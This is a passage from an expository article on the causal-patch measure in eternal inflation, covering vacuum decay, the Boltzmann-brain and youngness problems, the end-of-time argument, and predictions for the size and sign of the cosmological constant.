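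### Why every vacuum has to decay in time

Bousso and colleagues argue that the chance that a worldline enters a vacuum that decays too slowly is never small enough to compensate for the number of Boltzmann brains that form there. For example, if a vacuum lasts e^(10^80) years and the chance of entering it is e^(−10^40), the expected number of Boltzmann brains is e^(10^80 − 10^40), which is still practically e^(10^80).

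Let S be the entropy of the simplest possible Boltzmann brain, which roughly equals the number of particles in the brain. Such brains form at a rate below e^(−S). If a vacuum decays faster than it produces them, b_i/d_i is typically less than e^(−S), and if it decays more slowly, b_i/d_i is typically more than e^S. Only a comparably large difference in the number of visits could reverse the outcome.

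Three assumptions rule out such a difference. The first is that every path from the starting vacuum to a vacuum with observers of either kind passes through another de Sitter vacuum. This is plausible in string theory, where neighbouring vacua have very different cosmological constants. The second is that at least one path to each vacuum with observers avoids every intermediate de Sitter vacuum with a horizon entropy greater than S. The third is that one of these paths accounts for enough of the visits that ignoring all the others changes the total by much less than a factor of e^S.

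The number of visits then has a lower and an upper limit. When a de Sitter vacuum with horizon entropy s decays, each possible outcome has a probability of at least about e^(−s). Along the paths in question, the product of these probabilities is far larger than e^(−S). The first step away from the starting vacuum may be much less likely, but it contributes nearly the same factor for every destination, so that factor cancels in the ratio. The remaining differences in the number of visits are too small to offset b_i/d_i.

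Boltzmann brains therefore remain rare only if

d_i > b_i

in every vacuum where they can form. One exception is enough to make them dominate. Many vacua meet the condition trivially, because they have no chemistry that could produce a brain, or are too small to contain one.

Bousso and colleagues did this calculation for the scale-factor cutoff, which counts events until space has expanded by a given factor. They note that it also applies to the causal diamond with a different starting vacuum. The local counterpart of the scale-factor cutoff is a tube of fixed volume around a worldline. Its size differs from the diamond's, but the difference is negligible compared with numbers such as e^(10^70).

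### The problem of the starting vacuum

Fast decay does not help if the worldline starts in an empty vacuum where Boltzmann brains can form. Linde shows this with a high-energy vacuum, a low-energy vacuum and a terminal vacuum. Ordinary observers live in the low-energy vacuum, but only soon after it has formed from the high-energy one. If the worldline starts in the high-energy vacuum, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to entries into the low-energy vacuum is

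(rate of brain formation) / (total decay rate of the low-energy vacuum).

If the worldline starts in the low-energy vacuum, it has to jump up and fall back before there can be any ordinary observers. The ratio is then

(rate of brain formation) / (rate of upward jumps).

Decay into the terminal vacuum does not affect the comparison, because it shortens the time available for both. An upward jump from our vacuum is usually estimated to take about as long as the recurrence time, in which de Sitter space returns close to an earlier state. Freivogel puts this at e^(10^123) in units of about 10 billion years. A worldline that starts in the empty phase of our vacuum has a probability of only about e^(−10^70) of encountering a Boltzmann brain, but it is far less likely to encounter an ordinary observer. Nearly all causal patches of such worldlines therefore contain no observers, and nearly all the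 observers in the rest are Boltzmann brains.

One well-known theory of the beginning of the universe is therefore a serious difficulty for the causal-patch measure. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed a quantum state for the universe in which the probability of starting in a given vacuum rises exponentially with its entropy, which is greater when its positive cosmological constant is smaller. Linde concludes that a typical universe would then begin in the lowest de Sitter vacuum and fill with Boltzmann brains, even if every vacuum decayed quickly. Linde and Noorbala (2010) cite this analysis in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* when they call the causal diamond's Boltzmann-brain problem under Hartle–Hawking conditions "severe". The rival tunnelling proposal favours a high-energy start and is much better at avoiding the problem, though Linde does not think it is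 guaranteed to succeed. Linde leaves open the case of a small universe that closes on itself like a torus, which might start at almost any energy with similar ease.

Bousso and colleagues see no reason for the causal diamond to favour a starting vacuum with a tiny cosmological constant. But if one uses the equivalence with the light-cone time cutoff to choose the start, the worldline begins in the longest-lived de Sitter vacuum, whose cosmological constant may well be tiny. They reply that such a vacuum probably cannot produce Boltzmann brains. Its stability depends on physics at very high energies, which should have little to do with whether it has suitable particles and forces, so it is no more likely to allow complex structures than a vacuum picked at random.

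This is a reasonable answer for a single starting vacuum, but it does not work as well against Hartle and Hawking's proposal. Their rule gives some probability to every vacuum and favours an empty start in our own vacuum over a high-energy start by a factor of about e^(10^123). The suppression of Boltzmann brains, about e^(−10^70), is negligible in comparison. They would outnumber ordinary observers even if the lowest-energy vacuum were lifeless, so on the usual estimate of upward jumps the causal-patch measure needs a different theory of how the universe began.

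### How long string vacua last

Ordinary field theory does not require a vacuum to decay before it produces Boltzmann brains. Freivogel and Lippert (2008), in *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space*, point out that a high, wide energy barrier can make a vacuum last for about the recurrence time. If our vacuum lasted that long, e^(10^123) copies of the Earth would form by chance in our patch, even though each takes about e^(10^92) times 10 billion years to appear.

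String theory may be more restrictive. A very small cosmological constant requires many large contributions to cancel almost exactly, and Bousso and Freivogel expect each contribution to offer a way for the vacuum to decay. They would be surprised if none of these decays were fast enough, but they call the conclusion plausible rather than obvious.

Freivogel and Lippert tested it on a class of vacua that Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi proposed in 2003. These looked like good candidates for extreme stability because exact supersymmetry protects a vacuum from decay, and their departure from supersymmetry can be exponentially small. The departure comes from objects called anti-branes at the end of a long throat in the extra dimensions, and lengthening the throat weakens their effect. An earlier estimate implied that a longer throat would also enormously increase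 the vacuum's lifetime.

Freivogel and Lippert found that the vacuum's lifetime levels off as the throat gets longer. A longer throat would otherwise make the vacuum more stable, but it also lowers the tension of the bubble wall, which makes a bubble easier to form, and the two effects cancel. The lifetime is always less than about e^(10^22) times the vacuum's expansion time.

For a vacuum like ours, this is far below the time a Boltzmann brain takes to form. The margin is less certain for other vacua, because nobody knows how simple an observer can be. Freivogel and Lippert estimate that a vacuum with suitable physics produces its first Boltzmann brain after e^(10^40) expansion times, where the 40 is uncertain by 20 in either direction. Their limit on the lifetime is well below this central value but above the low end of the range, e^(10^20).

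The limit also depends on the geometry of the extra dimensions. The exponent grows as the fifth power of their Euler number. Freivogel and Lippert used the largest known value, about two million. A value ten times larger would raise the limit from e^(10^22) to e^(10^27). Freivogel and Lippert add that other ways of breaking supersymmetry might give much longer lifetimes, and that the construction is reliable only in a narrow range of cases.

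Freivogel and Kleban (2016), in *Vacua Morghulis*, went further and conjectured that no vacuum in string theory is completely stable, except for supersymmetric ones, which are borderline. They also proposed that every de Sitter vacuum decays much faster than its recurrence time. They argued partly by analogy with the weak gravity conjecture, which implies that charged black holes can always decay, and partly on the grounds that vacua must decay quickly if Boltzmann brains are not to dominate. The second argument is reasonable as a claim about string theory, but using it as evidence that the patch avoids Boltzmann brains would be circular. Freivogel and Kleban also acknowledge that decaying faster than the recurrence time is not enough to keep Boltzmann brains from dominating. In the example above, a vacuum with a lifetime of e^(10^80) years would decay far sooner than the recurrence time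 of e^(10^123) years, yet it would still produce about e^(10^80) Boltzmann brains.

A model from August 2026 gives much shorter lifetimes. In *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies*, Sidan A, Tom Banks and Willy Fischler place de Sitter universes inside black holes, within a larger universe. Each one merges with its surroundings after a time of order R ln(R/δ), where R is its horizon radius and δ is the initial distance between its horizon and the shell that encloses it. They emphasise that this is exponentially shorter than the recurrence time, although that alone would not be enough to avoid the Boltzmann-brain problem. If R is our horizon radius and δ is the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, the lifetime is only a few trillion years, up to a constant that depends on the model. A Boltzmann brain would be unlikely to form in that time. However, this is one special construction,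 and it does not establish that every vacuum in string theory decays so quickly.

### The odds across all vacua

Linde and Noorbala object that the decay condition has to hold in an exponentially large number of unexplored vacua. Since nobody knows whether it does, they suppose each vacuum has a 50% chance of meeting it. With only 100 vacua, the chance that all of them meet it is about 1 in 10^30. With the roughly 10^500 vacua that string theory may contain, the chance is effectively zero.

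The calculation treats the vacua as independent, which they may not be. If small cosmological constants always require ingredients that decay quickly, all the vacua could decay fast enough for that reason. But every vacuum must pass. Suppose that one vacuum in 10^100 can produce Boltzmann brains, and that each of these has one chance in 10^300 of decaying too slowly. Out of 10^500 vacua, about 10^100 would still fail. The causal-patch reply therefore depends on a general law about vacuum decay, and the evidence from one class of vacua does not establish one.

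Other measures face the same risk. In 2008 Freivogel and Lippert found that every proposed measure that had known predictions and had not already been ruled out required all vacua to decay before producing Boltzmann brains. A single vacuum that was able to produce Boltzmann brains and lived long enough to do so would have ruled out all of these measures.

### Two other ways to avoid Boltzmann brains

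The condition is unnecessary if Boddy, Carroll and Pollack are right that empty de Sitter space does not produce Boltzmann brains. Carroll explains in *Squelching Boltzmann Brains (And Maybe Eternal Inflation)*, a 2014 post on the blog Preposterous Universe, that their argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a quantum state evolves smoothly and never collapses.

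Carroll is very confident about the conclusion for pure de Sitter space but less so for a vacuum that can decay. The argument does not apply to theories in which quantum states really collapse at random, or to theories with hidden variables. The exception for a region with finitely many quantum states matters for Bousso, who treats the patch as all there is. However, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack say their conclusion can hold even in a description limited to one patch, provided the theory has at least one vacuum with a cosmological constant of zero. Their argument also rules out upward jumps from the vacuum, so a worldline that started in our empty vacuum would encounter no observers of either kind unless it reached another vacuum by decay.

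Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin (2021), in *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, accept that the fluctuations occur but point out that they also produce black holes. Lighter objects form exponentially more often, and the smallest black holes should have about the Planck mass, 2 × 10^-5 grams. If every Boltzmann brain is heavier than this, black holes form faster than Boltzmann brains in every vacuum. A worldline that falls into a black hole ends there, and Olum and colleagues argue that this should count as a form of decay, in which case the decay condition holds automatically.

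They also consider small regions of high-energy vacuum that look like black holes from outside but inflate inside. These would make upward jumps from a low-energy vacuum far more common than usually estimated. By Linde's formula, this could remove much of the difficulty with a low-energy start, although Olum and colleagues still require that the longest-lived vacuum be unable to produce Boltzmann brains. The rate of such jumps is uncertain because the standard tunnelling calculation does not cover them.

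Olum and colleagues worked out their proposal for the scale-factor cutoff, but it should carry over to the causal patch, because a patch also ends when its worldline does. A tiny black hole is much less likely to capture a given worldline than a bubble that fills the horizon is, but this reduces the rate by a factor negligible on the scale of e^(10^60). Still, the surrounding vacuum has not decayed, and Boltzmann brains would go on forming there after the count had stopped. The argument also depends on how light an observer can be. A human brain is far heavier than the Planck mass, but Olum and colleagues concede that a computer simulating one might not be, if the only limit were the number of bits it could store.

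## Tests by the age of observers, the end of time and the sign of the cosmological constant

A measure can keep Boltzmann brains rare and still be wrong. The proper-time cutoff, Linde's counterexample to Bousso and Freivogel, produces hardly any Boltzmann brains, but it leads to the youngness paradox, the prediction that almost all observers live much earlier after their big bang than we do.

### Why the proper-time cutoff favours the young

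In 2007 Bousso and colleagues traced the problem to the growth of the multiverse. At late times the volume of the whole grows as e^(3Ht), where H is the expansion rate of the fastest-expanding vacuum, and bubbles like ours form in proportion to that volume. Suppose the count stops at time t. A bubble with observers who live 13.7 billion years after their big bang must have formed at least 13.7 billion years before t. A bubble with observers at 13 billion years had another 0.7 billion years in which to form, and in that time the number of new bubbles grew by a factor of

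e^(3H × 0.7 billion years).

In string theory, 1/H for the fastest-expanding vacuum may be close to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Since 0.7 billion years is about 4 × 10^59 Planck times, the younger observers outnumber the older ones by a factor of about e^(10^60). Life might be somewhat rarer at 13 billion years, but far too little to compensate. Stopping the count later does not change the ratio, because both groups grow at the same rate.

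Observers one minute younger than us would outnumber us by a factor of about e^(3×10^45), so the most common observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance in the hot early universe and would see a much hotter sky than ours. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, cite Max Tegmark's estimate that the chance of finding the microwave background below 3 K would be 10^(−10^56). Its measured temperature is 2.7 K. Bousso and colleagues tried several modifications of the cutoff, including versions of one that Linde had proposed, but all of them still made 2.7 K extremely unlikely.

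The causal patch avoids this because it does not grow with the multiverse, so the enormous number of young bubbles beyond the horizon adds nothing to the count. It still favours earlier observers slightly, because expansion carries galaxies out of the patch. In comoving coordinates, in which galaxies keep fixed positions, the distance to the edge at time τ is

χ(τ) = ∫ dτ′/a(τ′),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today and the integral runs from τ to infinity. With standard cosmological values, the edge is about 16.3 billion light-years away at 13 billion years and 15.6 billion at 13.7 billion years. The cube of the ratio is about 1.14. If observers were equally common per unit of matter at both times, the younger group would therefore be only 14% larger.

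### Observers who cross the edge

The same calculation implies that about an eighth of the matter in the patch at 13 billion years has left it by 13.7 billion years. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel, Stefan Leichenauer and Vladimir Rosenhaus imagine people who look at their watches at 1 o'clock and again at 2 o'clock. If some leave the patch in between, it contains N_1 observations of 1 o'clock but only N_2 of 2 o'clock. A typical person who has seen 1 o'clock then has a probability of 1 − N_2/N_1 of never seeing 2 o'clock, and they conclude that time can end for that person before then.

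To estimate when this might happen to us, they spread observers evenly through the region now inside our horizon and calculated when each would leave. The average time remaining is 5.3 billion years, and there is a 50% chance that time ends within 3.7 billion years. Nobody would see anyone else disappear, because the edge moves at the speed of light and an observer would reach it before any light from the event arrived.

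Global time cutoffs have the same consequence, even though the cutoff recedes forever. If the number of births before time t grows as e^(γt) and everyone lives for a time Δt, the number of deaths before t equals the number of births before t − Δt. A fraction

1 − e^(−γΔt)

of all the people counted are therefore still alive at the cutoff, however late it comes. Under the proper-time cutoff, the growth is so fast that time would almost certainly end within the next second. The paper describes this as the youngness paradox "in a new guise", since the growth that makes older observers rare also makes survival improbable. The fact that we are still here rules out the proper-time cutoff, but it is no evidence against a measure that gives us billions of years.

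The paper uses two imagined civilisations to answer the objection that the end of time is only an artefact of where the count stops. In both, everyone is born at 1 o'clock by their own watch and should die just after 2. In one, births eventually stop and everyone lives out the full hour. In the other, a comet kills everybody at once. Records that stop before either event look identical, and both include many people who have seen only 1 o'clock. The complete history shows whether those people die early. An infinite multiverse has no complete history that yields definite proportions, so the cutoff has to define the set of possible outcomes. On this view, anyone who rejects the end of time must also reject typicality, eternal inflation or the use of a purely geometric cutoff.

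### The Guth–Vanchurin sleeping experiment

Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin devised a thought experiment that seems to support the end of time. A fair coin determines whether you sleep for a short or a long time, and you wake without knowing which. Suppose the short nap lasts a minute and the long one 3.7 billion years. By the estimate above, half of the long sleepers leave the patch before they wake, so two-thirds of the people who wake have had the short nap. Waking therefore changes the odds of a short nap from 1:1 to 2:1. If time can end, the sleeper learns on waking that it has not ended yet, but it is hard to see what the sleeper learns if everyone is certain to wake.

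Guth and Vanchurin reply that a global time cutoff does not require time to end. They first construct the multiverse as a grid of points with a rule that gives the probabilities of each state from the one before. This rule defines an endless multiverse, just as repeatedly adding one defines the endless series of whole numbers. They introduce the cutoff afterwards and use it only to compare frequencies. If the cutoff falls between a woman's 39th and 40th birthdays, she is counted as a 39-year-old at that stage. Similarly, half of the whole numbers up to N exceed N when doubled, but this does not mean there is a largest number.

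Guth and Vanchurin explain the sleeping experiment by the order of counting. Short sleepers wake sooner, so at any cutoff more of them have woken, although every long sleeper eventually wakes too. The order affects the share of short sleepers, just as rearranging the whole numbers can reduce the share of even ones to a third. People are therefore more likely to observe an outcome if they learn of it sooner, an effect Guth and Vanchurin call "time-delay bias". If the multiverse expands by a factor Z between the two alarms, the odds on waking are Z:1 in favour of the short nap. Someone who goes back to sleep and wakes at a fixed time after the long alarm, whatever the coin showed, should return to odds of 1:1.

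Guth and Vanchurin check that these probabilities are consistent by considering bets that pay out at different times. The bets break even if money earns interest at the rate at which the multiverse expands. They concede that some physicists may find time-delay bias offensively counter-intuitive. They also grant that the rival view may have an advantage, because if time ends, spacetime is finite and probabilities follow from simple counting, whereas their own rule has no known physical mechanism.

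Their reply does not apply directly to the causal patch, because it relies on a cutoff that recedes until it has included every event, and a galaxy that leaves the patch of a given worldline never comes back. However, a patch that starts in the longest-lived vacuum gives the same probabilities as the light-cone time cutoff, which does recede. One could therefore keep the patch's predictions and say that people who leave it go on living in a larger universe, where later events have less weight. The Boltzmann-brain calculation would not change, but one would have to give up Bousso and Freivogel's claim that the regions beyond the horizon are not part of reality.

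For those who keep that claim, *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* offers a less drastic interpretation. To an observer who stays outside a black hole, its horizon behaves like a hot membrane that absorbs and scrambles whatever falls in. The edge of the causal patch is also a horizon with a temperature, so an observer who reaches it might be destroyed by heat rather than by the end of time. This interpretation is unusual in claiming that this could happen to us.

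The paper also considers someone who tries to jump into a black hole in our galaxy. Averaged over all the patches that contain the jumper, time would probably end before they reached the horizon. This result would undermine a premise of Bousso's original argument for the patch, which relied on infalling observers crossing the horizon safely.

### The size of a positive cosmological constant

The loss of observers across the horizon also produces the measure's best prediction. In 2008 Bousso and colleagues gave the probability of observing a positive cosmological constant Λ as

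dP/d(log Λ) ∝ Λ^(1/2) e^(−3τ_obs/τ_Λ).

Here τ_obs is the time after the big bang at which observers live, and τ_Λ = √(3/Λ) is roughly when the constant begins to dominate the expansion. Three effects contribute to the formula:

- Larger constants are more common among the vacua, which gives a factor of Λ.
- A larger constant makes the patch smaller, which gives a factor of Λ^(−1/2).
- Once the constant dominates, matter leaves the patch exponentially fast, which gives the last factor.

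The distribution peaks where τ_Λ is three times τ_obs. Our τ_obs is about 0.87 τ_Λ, so the most likely cosmological constant is about a seventh of the one we measure. The formula also implies that about 7% of observers with a positive constant, or e^(−3×0.87), measure a larger one than ours. Our value is somewhat high but not surprising. This agreement is impressive for a number more than 120 orders of magnitude below the Planck scale.

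Counting observers per unit of ordinary matter, as earlier versions of Weinberg's argument did, favours a cosmological constant about 5,000 times larger than ours. Such a constant still allows galaxies to form, and that method, unlike the causal-patch measure, does not penalise it for driving them apart afterwards. If the constant came to dominate the expansion when the universe was two billion years old, the density of galaxies at our time would be about a billion times lower. Bousso and colleagues argued that the scale-factor cutoff also favours values up to 5,000 times too large, once one allows for the collapse of matter into galaxies.

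The successful prediction is hard to separate from the end of time. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* describes two generations of observers, one at τ_Λ and one at ten times τ_Λ, that are equally numerous per unit of matter. The prediction works only if the later generation gets much less weight, which it does because most of its members have left the patch.

*Geometric origin of coincidences and hierarchies in the landscape* (Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues, 2010) extended the prediction to vacua with different particle physics, without assuming that observers need galaxies. It assumed that the number of observers per unit of mass grows faster than in proportion to time, because complex life takes time to evolve and later structures need less energy. Under this assumption, for positive cosmological constants, the probability that τ_obs and τ_Λ agree to within a factor of ten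 is more than 90%.

The calculation also implies that both times, in Planck units, are roughly the square root of the number of vacua that can support observers. The observed values of about 10^61 would therefore require about 10^122 such vacua. Hebecker (2020), in *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse*, cites an estimate of 10^272,000 solutions of string theory. Unless almost all of them cannot support observers, the measure would predict observers who live far later than we do and a cosmological constant far smaller than ours.

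### The sign of the constant

String theory also has vacua with negative cosmological constants. In 2008 Bousso and colleagues expected these to receive somewhat more weight than vacua with positive constants, but not enough to make our observation unlikely. In *Negative vacuum energy densities and the causal diamond measure* (2009), Salem worked out the full distribution and found a much larger imbalance. To avoid counting observers where none could live, Salem included only galaxies with the same mass, age and density at formation as the Milky Way, in universes that differ from ours only in the constant. Of the observers in such galaxies, 99.6% measure a smaller constant than we do, and for most of them it is negative.

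The cause is the shape of the patch. With a negative constant, the patch is everything that can send a signal to the final crunch. At a given time it contains much more matter than the patch in a universe with a positive constant of the same size. Salem found that about 6% of observers with a positive constant measure a larger value than ours, close to the estimate from the 2008 formula. Only 0.4% of all observers measure a positive constant larger than ours, so about 93% of all observers must have a negative constant.

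The share of observers who would measure a smaller cosmological constant than ours, 99.6%, stayed between 98.7% and 99.7% when the assumed time between a galaxy's formation and the appearance of observers was varied from zero to ten billion years. A more serious uncertainty is that galaxies collide more often when the constant is smaller, which might prevent life. But even after excluding every constant below minus a quarter of our value, Salem found that the share was still 99.4%. This is a poor prediction, since it gives our observation a one-in-250 chance, but the problem is far less severe than the youngness paradox. Salem allows that someone with strong theoretical reasons for the measure might accept it.

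Bousso and Leichenauer (2009), in *Predictions from Star Formation in the Multiverse*, confirmed the result with a detailed model of how stars form in other universes. When they assumed that observers appear ten billion years after their stars, 99.7% of observers measured a smaller constant than ours. The causal diamond did better than the patch. In this study the diamond began when inflation ended and hot matter filled space, so it left out distant matter that the patch includes at early times. This difference affects the test, though it hardly matters for Boltzmann brains.

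They also found a worse problem for the patch in universes with enough spatial curvature to affect the expansion before the constant does. For negative constants, the probability then increases as 1/|Λ| as Λ approaches zero, so the patch predicts a negative constant with the smallest magnitude available in any vacuum with observers. If string theory allows values much closer to zero than ours, this prediction rules out the measure, unless long inflation has made nearly all such universes flat.

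Bousso and Leichenauer suggested applying the causal patch only to vacua with a positive cosmological constant. In December 2010 Bousso and colleagues concluded that its use for negative constants was "ruled out unless much stronger anthropic requirements are imposed", meaning stricter conditions for the existence of observers. They reached the same conclusion for two other local measures. They also suspected that the patch does not apply to vacua where the constant is exactly zero, because it can give infinite answers there.

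This restriction has some independent support. The analogy behind light-cone time is convincing only for regions with a positive cosmological constant, and Bousso had proved his first version of the equivalence only for such regions before Salem's result appeared. But the argument from black holes gives no reason to treat the signs differently. With the restriction, the measure also cannot explain why we observe a positive constant rather than a negative one. In a 2011 review, Freivogel nevertheless kept the causal patch among the few serious candidates, after conflicts with observation had eliminated many others.

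The restriction barely weakens the reply to the Boltzmann-brain problem. The patch still includes Boltzmann brains, which form where the constant is positive, and vacuum decay still limits their number. Leaving out ordinary observers with a negative constant reduces the total number of ordinary observers by a factor of about 14 on Salem's figures. That factor is negligible when the expected number of Boltzmann brains per visit to a vacuum like ours is about e^(−10^70).
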